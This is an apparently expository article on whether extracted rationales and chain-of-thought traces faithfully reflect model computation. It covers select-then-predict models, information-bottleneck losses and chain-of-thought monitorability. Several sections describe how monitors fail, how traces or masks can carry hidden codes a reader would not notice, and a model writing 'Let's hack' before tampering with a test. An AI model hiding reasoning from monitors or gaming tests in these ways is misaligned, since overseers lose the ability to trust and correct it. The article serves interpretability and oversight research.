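# Do Sparse Rationales and Shortened Reasoning Traces Reflect a Model's Computation?

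## Extracted rationales, chains of thought and what faithfulness means

Neural networks that classify or write text work by arithmetic on very large sets of numbers, and nobody can read the reason for an answer directly from that arithmetic. People who want a reason therefore tend to look at text that comes with the answer. This may be a rationale, which is a subset of the input text offered as the basis of the prediction, or a chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, which is the text a language model writes before its final answer. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation that produced the output. Rationales and chains of thought can be short, fluent and convincing without being faithful.

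*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) gives the example of a beer review that awards five stars for look and four for smell. The reviewer also says that the beer was not what they expected, was delicious, had little carbonation and smelled of caramel. A model that predicts the score for look should pick out the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and compute its five stars from that phrase.

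*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a chain of thought with a word problem in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, answered 27 when its prompt included one sample question with only the final answer. When the sample answer also showed its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. Today's reasoning models don't need such a sample, because developers train them to reason at length before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers.

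### Learning to select a rationale

Earlier work with rationales relied on people to mark the important words by hand. Lei and colleagues trained their system to select the words using only the reviews and their star ratings. A selector (their "generator") reads the whole review and assigns each word a probability of being kept. Sampling from those probabilities produces the mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which words are kept. A predictor (their "encoder") then receives only the kept words and outputs the rating. Models built this way are called select-then-predict models.

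They made two demands of the rationale. It had to be short and coherent, meaning a few words that form phrases and not a scatter of isolated ones. And it had to be sufficient: the kept words alone should lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text. Training turns both demands into a single cost:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of words kept) + λ₂ × (number of switches between kept and dropped words)

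The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much brevity and continuity count against accuracy. Because each word is either in or out, the selector's choice has no smooth gradient for training to follow. Training instead samples a few masks for each review, computes the total loss for each mask, and shifts the selector's probabilities towards the masks with lower loss. Lei and colleagues explicitly assume that a short selection is also interpretable. The first term compares the prediction with the true rating. There is no separate full-text model to explain, so the rationale is meant to explain the predictor's own prediction.

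The data came from about 1.5 million BeerAdvocate reviews. Ratings for different aspects of a beer tend to rise and fall together, so Lei and colleagues trained on subsets in which they had reduced that correlation. They tested on 994 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence with the aspect it discussed. For appearance, the better of their two selectors kept 14% of the text, and 96.3% of the words it kept were in sentences about appearance. It kept 7% of the text for smell and 7% for palate, with 95.1% and 80.2% of those words in sentences about the right aspect. It outperformed a baseline that picked words by attention weight (how heavily the network weights each word when it combines them), which reached 80.6% for appearance, 88.4% for smell and 65.3% for palate.

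In a second experiment, the task was to find similar questions on a forum for Ubuntu users. Rationales containing about 12% of the question text scored 54.6 on a standard measure of retrieval accuracy, against 53.0 for the full body of the question. This is decent evidence of sufficiency, meaning that the rationale works as well as the full text. The 96% figure shows instead that the selector chose the text a person would have chosen.

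### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the distinction that most later work uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have one without the other. For example, a text generator attached to a classifier and trained on human-written explanations will produce output that sounds right but need not reflect how the classifier reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual grounds. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because it encourages the judge to rely on the model without good reason.

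They therefore argue that human approval cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one. Comparing explanations with human-marked answers has the same defect. It rewards the model for selecting the text people think it should use, but an explanation should also account for wrong predictions. By this standard, the precision figures for beer reviews measure plausibility.

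Showing that an explanation helps users make better decisions doesn't show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when it highlights content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not reflect what the model relied on.

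The same caution applies to the chain of thought about apples. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had ended in a correct answer and found the logic and arithmetic correct in all but two. This shows that the model can write sound reasoning, but not whether it used that reasoning. In two control experiments, they had the model write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, or write the reasoning only after the answer. Accuracy stayed at about the level of ordinary prompting in both, so the words before the answer improved accuracy in a way that extra computing time alone did not. It is harder to say how much of the computation those words describe. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window" on the model's behaviour and left a full account of the underlying computation as an open question.

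Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is much smaller than the process it describes, so it must lose information, and the two will diverge on some input. A yes-or-no test will therefore return "no" for every method, which is correct but not very useful. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. They left open how exactly to measure this, and the problem remains unsolved because a model's computation can't be compared directly with a text. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) follows the usual practice of measuring behaviour instead. It checks whether reading the trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to related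 questions.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, and no single test detects all of them. In the apples example, the model might compute the answer, 9, as soon as it has processed the question and then write a justification. It might need the extra computation that comes with writing more text, even though the words do not describe that computation. Or its choice and order of words might carry information that an ordinary reader would never notice.

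### Monitorability

Many people who want to oversee AI systems now ask for monitorability, a narrower property, instead of faithfulness. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines it as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether they are harmful. The monitor is usually another language model that reads the trace, so success depends on both what the trace contains and what the monitor can extract from it. The paper gives the example of a model whose output is faithful but in French. That model is unmonitorable for a monitor that knows no French, even though its output may contain all the necessary information.

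They score a monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it catches by the share of negative cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. The score doesn't measure anything about the model's internal computation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that doesn't either. It assesses legibility, which is whether a human can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a human would need to reach the same output. The trace "23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9" would do well on both even if the model had computed 9 in some other way.

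Korbak and colleagues, a large group from several AI companies and institutes, grant that traces are incomplete representations of a model's reasoning but argue that they can still be a valuable layer of safety. For example, if a model writes "Let's hack" before it tampers with a test, a reader can detect the plan from the trace even if the trace omits other parts of the reasoning.

Still, evidence of faithfulness is not evidence of monitorability, or vice versa. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three language models judge another model's analysis of security flaws, given the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 held-out cases the jury matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. In one case the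 analysis reported a memory overflow that cannot happen, and the jury accepted it unanimously. Judging that claim did not depend on whether the trace was faithful, so the failure was the monitor's. In the paper's other study, a monitor could detect when a hint had changed a model's answer, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, and the study did not verify whether the traces were faithful.

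### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Much of the theory about short rationales and short traces uses three quantities from information theory. A coin is enough to explain them.

Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right.

Mutual information, written I(U; V), measures how much knowing V reduces uncertainty about U, on average. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin land and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten, at random. The report reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits about the coin. If the friend were right only half the time, the report would carry no information, but if the friend were always wrong, it would carry the full bit, because the listener could reverse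 it. Mutual information therefore measures what someone who knows how V relates to U could learn about U from V, even if the words in V don't mean what they appear to mean.

KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. For distributions P and Q, it is D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q), the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes that follow P using a code designed for Q. It is zero only when P and Q are the same. Before the friend speaks, the odds are 50/50; after the word "heads" they are 90/10. The divergence of the new odds from the old is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. This matches the earlier figure because mutual information is the average KL divergence between the odds after the report and the odds before it. Swapping P and Q gives a different result, about 0.74 bits.

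Entropy and mutual information also have conditional forms. I(U; V | W) is the information V provides about U to someone who already knows W. For a listener who saw the coin land, the friend's report provides 0 bits of information about the result.

### What the answering model can see

That last case is close to the situation of a language model with a chain of thought. Write X for the input or prompt, Z for the rationale or trace, O for the model's output and Y for the correct answer. (When a monitor comes into it, A is the attribute the monitor looks for.) In a select-then-predict model, information travels along a single line:

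X → Z → O

The predictor receives only the words of the review that survived the mask. A later paper by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, reports that the literature accepts a rationale as faithful because it was provably the predictor's only input. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) likewise infers that the design ensures the selected words were responsible for the classification. If the sentence about caramel is not in Z, the predictor cannot have received it. But the selector did receive it as part of X, and the rationale does not record how the selector used it. In their earlier paper, Jacovi and Goldberg warned that "inherent interpretability" is a claim that needs testing.

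A language model that answers after a chain of thought has a second route:

X → Z, and (X, Z) → O

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to compute each new word from all the text before it, including the prompt. Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, point out that Z is therefore not the only channel from the question to the answer, and they change the bottleneck objective to allow for this. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, base their formal treatment of monitoring on the same diagram. When the model writes "9", it may be using the "3 + 6" in its trace, the 23, the 20 and the 6 in the question, or both. Something in the prompt can therefore affect the answer without ever appearing in the trace.

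The model may still need the trace even though the second route exists. Information in a transformer moves upward through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the trace. The model therefore needs Z on hard problems but may write it without needing it on easy ones, and the boundary between the two moves as models improve. Davies and Bearman recount that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that the set of tasks the model can complete with no chain of thought "is greatly expanded" and that its traces are substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models.

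Shortening a rationale therefore removes text from the predictor's input as well as from what the reader sees. Shortening a reasoning trace leaves the model with the whole prompt, so it may still compute what the removed sentences said without showing it to the reader.

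## How an information bottleneck selects a short rationale

Lei and colleagues used a training loss that adds a fixed penalty for every word the selector keeps. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) replaced that penalty with one derived from information theory. Their model still has a selector that reads the whole text and a predictor that reads only the rationale, but the selector keeps or drops whole sentences. They wanted to set the length of the rationale in advance and lose as little accuracy as possible.

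### The objective and its bound

The information bottleneck is older than its use for rationales. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how to compress a signal without losing the relevant part of it, and they let a second variable determine what is relevant. A transcript of a speech takes far fewer bits than the recording and preserves the words. Somebody who wants to recognise the speaker has to preserve something else about the same recording. With rationales, the signal is the input text X, the second variable is the correct answer Y, and the compressed version is Z. Training looks for the Z that minimises

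I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term is the information Z retains about the text, and the second is the information Z provides about the answer. The weight β sets how much more information about the text Z can retain for each extra bit it provides about the answer. At β = 0, the best Z is the same for every text, so it carries no information. As β grows, Z becomes as detailed as the text allows.

Neither term is practical to compute for a neural network, because each requires an average over every text that could have produced a given Z. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both with quantities that a network can compute. For the second term, they train a predictor q(y|z) to guess the answer from Z. On average, no predictor can give the correct answer a higher log probability than the true distribution of Y given Z does, because the shortfall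 is a KL divergence and a KL divergence is never negative. This puts a floor under the information:

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)]

H(Y) is the uncertainty of the answers themselves, which training can't change, so a better predictor raises the floor. The first term requires knowing how often each Z occurs across all texts. Alemi and colleagues substitute a distribution r(z) of their own choosing, and the same argument now gives a ceiling:

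I(X;Z) ≤ E[D(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))]

Putting the two together gives a loss that ordinary training can minimise:

loss = E[−log q(y|z)] + β D(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))

β has changed places. It now multiplies the compression term, so a large β means strong compression, the reverse of its meaning in the first formula. Alemi and colleagues point out that both conventions are in use, and Paranjape and colleagues switch from one to the other between their first two equations.

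In tests on images of handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues got their best results when Z carried roughly 10 to 100 bits about the image. Errors rose steeply when it carried less than log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, the minimum needed to tell ten digits apart. But their Z was a list of up to 256 noisy numbers, which people can't read as an explanation.

### From a list of numbers to a mask

To make Z readable, Paranjape and colleagues define it as the input under a mask, z = m ⊙ x, where each entry of m is 1 for a sentence that stays and 0 for one that goes. The selector reads the text and gives sentence j its own probability of staying, θⱼ. In place of r(z) they put the simplest possible rule, under which every sentence stays with the same probability π whatever the text says. If people mark about 10% of such texts as rationale, π can be 0.1. The loss becomes

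loss = E[−log q(y | m ⊙ x)] + β Σⱼ D(θⱼ ‖ π)

with D(θ‖π) = θ ln(θ/π) + (1−θ) ln((1−θ)/(1−π))

With natural logarithms, the penalty is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If π = 0.1, a sentence with a keep-probability of 0.9 has a penalty of 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), which is 0.8 × 2.197, or about 1.76 nats. At a keep-probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 ln 5 + 0.5 ln(5/9), or about 0.51 nats. At 0.1, the penalty is zero because both logarithms are ln 1. A sentence that is certain to be dropped (θ = 0) still has a penalty of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats.

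Suppose a review has ten sentences. A selector that gives every sentence a probability of 0.1, regardless of the text, has a penalty of zero. One that is certain to keep a particular sentence and drop the other nine has a penalty of 2.30 + 9 × 0.105, or about 3.25 nats. Both keep one sentence on average, so the added penalty comes from letting the mask depend on the text. Training favors the second selector only if the chosen sentence improves the prediction by at least as much as the penalty.

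### Charging by the sentence instead

If the penalty instead adds λ to the loss for each kept sentence, both selectors in the example incur an average penalty of λ, and an empty selection has the smallest penalty. The two penalties also treat moderately useful sentences differently. Suppose that keeping a sentence lowers the prediction loss by g nats, regardless of which others are kept. Under the count penalty, the best keep-probability is 1 if g is above λ and 0 if it is below. Under the KL penalty with β = 1, the best odds of keeping the sentence are π/(1−π) × eᵍ. For π = 0.1, a gain of 1 nat gives a keep-probability of about 0.23, a gain of 3 nats gives 0.69 and a gain of 5 nats gives 0.94. Paranjape and colleagues suspect that this is why their masks varied more in length from one text to another than masks from a norm penalty (the usual name for a penalty on the size of the mask).

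Norm penalties can aim at a chosen length too. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, penalised the expected number of kept words and let training adjust λ until the selector reached a target rate. They drew the mask values from a distribution that often yields exactly 0 or 1 but still allows training with gradients. On the beer reviews, they matched the selection rates of the model of Lei and colleagues or came in one percentage point lower. Of the words selected for appearance, 98.1% were in sentences about appearance; the corresponding figures were 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. The largest improvement over the model of Lei and colleagues was for palate, up from 80.2%. Norm penalties are still in use. *TEFM* (2026), which selects features from structured data, states its objective with a sparse prior over masks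 much like π, but trains with a penalty on the total size of the mask.

### What the KL term leaves out

The loss above omits a term from the bound it came from. In their appendix, Paranjape and colleagues derive the full divergence for z, which includes a second term, −θⱼ log p(x), that penalizes the content of the text that gets through. If θⱼ is uncorrelated with how probable the text is, this term averages to πH(X), which they treat as a constant and drop. The remaining penalty depends only on the keep-probabilities, so a long sentence full of evidence gets the same penalty as a short one with no evidence and the same keep-probability.

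Making the mask independent of the text X doesn't necessarily remove information from the rationale Z. A mask of all ones is the same for every text, so it is independent of X, but it makes Z identical to X. The paper acknowledges this and avoids it by holding π, the prior probability of keeping each sentence, below 0.5. With π at 0.1, keeping every sentence of a ten-sentence text with certainty would incur a penalty of 23 nats.

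Another experiment in the appendix let training adjust π as well. Using the bottleneck loss without the missing piece, the model ended up keeping 98% of the sentences in film reviews and 96% in a fact-checking task. Restoring the piece, at a weight chosen by hand, lowered the shares to 45% and 14%. With a norm penalty and an adjustable threshold, the model kept 99% and 98%. The rationales in the main experiments are therefore short because the researchers fixed π in advance, and the method doesn't determine how much of a text the answer needs.

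### Sampling in training and ranking at test time

An all-or-nothing mask provides no gradient for training, so Lei and colleagues sampled masks. Paranjape and colleagues found that approach unstable and instead used a method from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016).

The method draws two random numbers from a fixed distribution, one for "keep" and one for "drop", and adds each to the log probability of its option. It then subtracts the "drop" total from the "keep" total, divides the difference by a temperature, and passes the result through an S-shaped function to get a mask value between 0 and 1. This replaces the all-or-nothing choice of the option with the larger total, which would keep the sentence with probability exactly θ. For θ = 0.9, the two log probabilities differ by ln 9, about 2.2. If the draw for "keep" is 1 lower than the draw for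 "drop", the totals differ by 1.2, and the mask value is about 0.85 at a temperature of 0.7 and above 0.999 at a temperature of 0.1. Because the randomness comes from outside the network, the slope of the prediction loss can be calculated back through the mask value to θ.

Jang and colleagues explain that a low temperature gives values close to 0 or 1 but very noisy gradients, while a high temperature gives steadier gradients but values farther from 0 and 1. They usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training. Paranjape and colleagues kept it at 0.7 throughout, so their predictor trains on fractional mask values rather than complete deletions.

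At test time, the model ranks the sentences by θ instead of sampling, and keeps the top fraction π (20% when π is 0.2). This makes the output repeatable and gives every method under comparison the same budget. It also gives every text a rationale of the same relative length, regardless of how much of the text is evidence. The predictor, a transformer, applies the mask in every layer so that it relies only on the kept sentences. If the task includes a question, the question always stays visible.

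### Results on ERASER and BeerAdvocate

Most of the tests used ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled from existing datasets in which people had marked the supporting text. Paranjape and colleagues used five of its tasks. For FEVER, the model judges whether a source text supports or refutes a claim, and for MultiRC, whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true. For Movies, it judges whether a film review is positive. For BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. For Evidence Inference, it judges whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome.

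The table gives their test scores, averaged over five training runs. Its norm penalty is a modified version that is zero once the mask is shorter than π. Overlap measures agreement with the text people had marked, out of 100.

| Task | Full text | Norm penalty | Bottleneck | 25% annotated | Overlap, bottleneck | Overlap, 25% annotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 45.5 | 66.6 |
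| MultiRC | 66.8 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 24.3 | 54.4 |
| Movies | 91.0 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 39.6 | 43.4 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 63.7 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 16.5 | 32.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 44.7 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 |

The bottleneck model scored within half a point of the full-text model on BoolQ and seven points below it on Movies. It beat the norm penalty on every task, though by less than two points on four of the five. On the beer reviews, its squared error was 0.016, compared with 0.015 for the full-text model and 0.018 for the norm penalty.

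Much of the lost accuracy must come from choosing the wrong sentences, not just from brevity. A predictor that Paranjape and colleagues trained and tested on the human-marked rationales scored 97.0 on Movies and 85.9 on BoolQ, well above the full-text model. In one error, the model judged a negative review of *Babe: Pig in the City* to be positive based on sentences that praised the original film. In another, it accepted the claim that "unforced labor" is a reason for human trafficking, when its source text mentioned forced labour. Paranjape and colleagues guess from these rationales what went wrong, as a reader could, but they didn't check their guesses against the model.

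The two penalties differed most clearly in how well they controlled rationale length, which Paranjape and colleagues measured as the share of sentences the masks kept. On BoolQ, with a target of 20%, the bottleneck selector kept 22% on average and the norm penalty kept 4%. On MultiRC, with a target of 25%, they kept 26% and 11%. Paranjape and colleagues did not test the self-adjusting λ of Bastings and colleagues, which was built to meet such a target, so the results don't show that only an information bottleneck can meet one.

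Annotation helped more than the choice of penalty. When 25% of the training examples came with human-marked rationales, the model nearly matched one that reads the full text on FEVER and MultiRC, and the overlap between its rationales and human ones rose by 21 and 30 points. But this version replaces the KL term with one that rewards agreement with the marked sentences, so the improvement is not evidence for the bottleneck. On BoolQ, annotation roughly doubled the overlap, from 16.5 to 32.3, but the task score fell from 65.2 to 63.4.

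### What these scores measure

The overlap score is lenient. It divides the number of words two passages share by the number of words that appear in either, and counts a match when the ratio passes a threshold. DeYoung and colleagues set that threshold at 0.5 and Paranjape and colleagues at 0.1. Two 20-word passages with four words in common have a ratio of 4/36, or 0.11, so they match at the lower threshold. On Movies and MultiRC, the full-text baseline scored higher on overlap (47.3 and 29.2) than the bottleneck model, although it doesn't select a rationale. Paranjape and colleagues also chose their settings, including π, to maximise overlap on held-out examples, and for the beer reviews they had to use the test set for this.

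A stricter overlap score would still measure only plausibility, as DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge. Their benchmark includes scores based on deleting text, intended to test faithfulness, but Paranjape and colleagues reported only task performance and agreement with people. They relied on the select-then-predict design for faithfulness.

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, retrained the bottleneck model and found similar gaps. It scored 87.8 on FEVER, against 90.7 for a model given the full text, and 65.4 on MultiRC, against 70.7. They then inserted a misleading sentence into each test text. After a passage about Jennifer Lopez's marriage, for example, they added that Jason Bourne was unmarried. The full-text model lost 12.8 points on FEVER and the bottleneck model lost 5.2, which is some evidence that the selector shields the predictor from misleading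 text. On hotel reviews, the selector did not protect the predictor. It selected the adjective in the inserted sentence, "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", 98.5% of the time, and the bottleneck model lost 34.8 points, more than the full-text model.

Training their model with human annotation made its rationales agree more with people's but made its predictor easier to mislead. On MultiRC, annotation raised agreement from 15.8 to 36.1, but it also raised the share of inserted sentences that the selector kept, from 35.8% to 58.7%. Under attack, the model lost 5.0 points with annotation and 1.8 without it.

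### FRESH: training the parts separately

In all of these models the selector and the predictor learn together, and this is where much of the trouble in training comes from. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found that the models of Lei and colleagues and of Bastings and colleagues tended to select either the entire text or none of it. Their alternative, FRESH, separates the work into steps:

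1. A support model learns to predict the answer from the full text. Its predictions aren't used. It serves only to give each word an importance score, taken either from its attention weights or from its gradients, meaning how strongly its output responds to a small change in the word.
2. An extractor turns the scores into a rationale of fixed length. It can keep the highest-scoring words wherever they are, or the unbroken passage with the highest total. A simple rule is enough, though the extractor can also be a model in its own right that learns from these selections and from human annotation.
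3. A new classifier learns the task from the extracted rationales and never sees anything else.

The rationale's length is a setting, so there is no mask to sample and no penalty to tune. The importance scores don't have to explain the support model faithfully, because the final classifier receives only the words selected using those scores.

Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on five datasets, with rationales containing 10% to 30% of the text. Its best variant scored below a full-text model on all five. The gap was small on film reviews (0.94 against 0.95) and MultiRC (0.67 against 0.68), and wider on news topics (0.91 against 0.94) and medical trials (0.68 against 0.73). It was largest on single sentences from film reviews, where keeping a fifth of about 17 words lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.81. The jointly trained model of Lei and colleagues did slightly better than FRESH on news topics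 (0.92) and worse on the other four. Its scores also varied more with the random starting point. On the single sentences, one version ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, while FRESH with attention scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.82.

The comparison may be unfair to the older models. Jain and colleagues trained only the top two layers of each transformer, and they note that blanking out words, as Bastings and colleagues do, may work badly in that setting. Still, on film reviews, FRESH lost one point with 30% of the words, while the bottleneck model lost seven with 40% of the sentences. The set-ups differ too much to compare these results directly, but a short rationale can evidently support accurate predictions without an information bottleneck.

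A sufficient rationale may not require much selection, at least on some tasks. Jain and colleagues showed people only the rationales for 100 film reviews and asked whether each review was positive. People were right 92% of the time with the unbroken passages from FRESH and 84% of the time with random passages of the same length. Film reviews repeat their verdict so often that many different fragments are sufficient, so the success of one fragment is little evidence that a model reading the full text would have depended on it.

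*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* departs further from the bottleneck. It trains its classifier on the unaltered text because a mask might remove crucial information. It separately trains the mask so that the correct label can be predicted from the selected words but not from the rest.

Jain and colleagues call the rationales from FRESH faithful by construction. But they admit that they can't readily say why the method selected a particular rationale and don't clearly understand how the classifier uses it.

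## What the select-then-predict design proves and what it leaves open

The case for calling select-then-predict rationales faithful is that text the selector leaves out cannot contribute to the prediction, a property that *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls certification of exclusion. Attention weights give no such guarantee, because a transformer mixes information between words as it processes them, as Jain and colleagues point out. A word with almost no weight may still have influenced the prediction through other words.

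The select-then-predict design guarantees that the predictor computes the output O from the rationale Z alone. If two reviews have the same Z after masking, the predictor gives both the same output, whatever else they contain. This needs no experiment to confirm and holds however complicated the predictor is, provided that the mask removes the dropped text. If the task includes a question that stays visible, the predictor's whole input is the rationale plus the question.

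The guarantee that unselected words don't affect the prediction holds only for a fixed mask, and it is false as a claim about the whole model. The predictor never sees unselected words, but the selector reads the whole input, so changing an unselected word may change the mask and, with it, the prediction. Jain and colleagues limit their claim accordingly, describing their rationales as faithful "with respect to" the predictor.

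### Answers in code

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives the simplest example of how this design can fail. Suppose there are two classes and the full text always determines the correct one. The selector identifies the class from the full text, then keeps only the first word for one class and only the last word for the other. The predictor can be right every time by checking whether the word came from the start or the end of the text. The rationale is sufficient and as short as possible, but it doesn't explain how the selector identified the class. Yu and colleagues call this degeneration. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe a version in which the selector keeps a comma for one class and a full stop for the other.

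Cleaning the data doesn't prevent this. Good and bad reviews both contain full stops, so in the original text a full stop is no evidence of the rating. But if a selector keeps full stops mainly from good reviews, a full stop in the selected text becomes evidence of a good rating. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to training, which treats the selector's output as a fair sample of the data even though the selector has shaped it. They give an admittedly cherry-picked example in which a trained model correctly predicted a beer review's positive rating for appearance from a single full stop.

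Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that the training objective can favour such codes. Their first lemma covers selectors and predictors that learn together, under three conditions:

- the input fully determines the answer;
- there are at least as many features (words, say, or pixels) as possible answers;
- the penalty grows with the number of features selected.

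The best possible selector then keeps at most one feature per input. In the proof, the selector classifies the input and keeps the feature assigned to that class. For star ratings, it could keep the first word for one star, the second for two stars, and so on up to five. If the real evidence is the phrase "not good", this selector would not keep both words. A related lemma covers inputs that leave the answer uncertain, using each mask to stand for a different set of probabilities. Ten words allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masks.

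These lemmas describe the optimum. Training may not reach it, and a single selected word may happen to be good evidence, so the lemmas don't establish how often real models use codes.

Jacovi and Goldberg place such codes in a wider category, Trojan explanations, which carry information in a way their readers would not expect. The code may be the pattern of the mask or an arbitrary assignment of symbols to classes. The selector can also signal one class by omission if it keeps evidence only for the others and the predictor chooses that class when it receives no evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg predicted several models' decisions from the mask alone with better-than-chance accuracy, though they note that this doesn't prove the predictors used the mask's pattern.

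### Real evidence, hidden reasons

The second lemma of Jethani and colleagues shows that a rationale can look right while omitting a feature the selector used. This can happen when one feature decides which others matter. In their example, the task is to predict death among patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, imaging of the heart is the best guide to the patient's prospects, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the appropriate image. Because the predictor can distinguish the two kinds of image, also passing on the troponin value would increase the penalty without improving the prediction. The lemma proves that when each branch uses a different set of features, the preferred optimum leaves out features that only choose the branch. A doctor reading the rationale would see a relevant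 scan but no sign that troponin was used.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more troubling case, the dominant selector, using an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that in the training data "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", since people also write "not disappointed". Suppose too that the selector has learned from human-marked rationales that avoid citing the country. The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes on "disappointed". If it passes on "disappointed" only after classifying a review as negative, the predictor learns that the word reliably signals a negative review. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction, although "Iran" never reached the predictor. To the user, the model seems to have innocently misread "disappointed".

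In both examples, the selector makes a hidden prediction before it selects the rationale, so the design becomes what Jacovi and Goldberg call predict-select-predict. They argue that people understand a rationale either as a summary made before the decision or as evidence chosen afterward to support it, and that select-then-predict training guarantees neither.

### Interlocking

A poor rationale can also result without any code or hidden decision. The interlocking paper imagines a text of two sentences, of which the first is the better evidence. Early in training, the selector happens to keep only the second, so the predictor learns to use only the second. The paper gives payoffs for the four combinations, shown here as losses, so lower is better:

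| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The loss in the bottom-right cell is 2. It rises to 10 if only the selector changes and to 20 if only the predictor changes, so both must change together to reach the cell with the lowest loss.

The paper proves that this is a general feature of the objective. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is linear in p, the probability of keeping sentence 1. Training the predictor to suit the selector gives the lowest of these lines at each p, and the lowest of several lines forms a concave curve, which tends to have its minima at the ends. With the two predictors in the table, the lines are 20 − 19p and 2 + 8p. As p increases from 0 to 1, the lower of the two rises from 2 to about 7.3 at p = 2/3, then falls to 1, so a selector that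 starts near p = 0 and changes gradually would have to get much worse before it got better.

An interlocked predictor does use the second sentence, so the rationale accurately shows what the predictor relies on, but it misleads anyone who takes it for the best evidence in the text. The paper's remedy is to train another predictor alongside the first. This extra predictor reads all the sentences, each weighted by its probability of being selected, and is not used in the finished model.

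### What the bottleneck charges for a code

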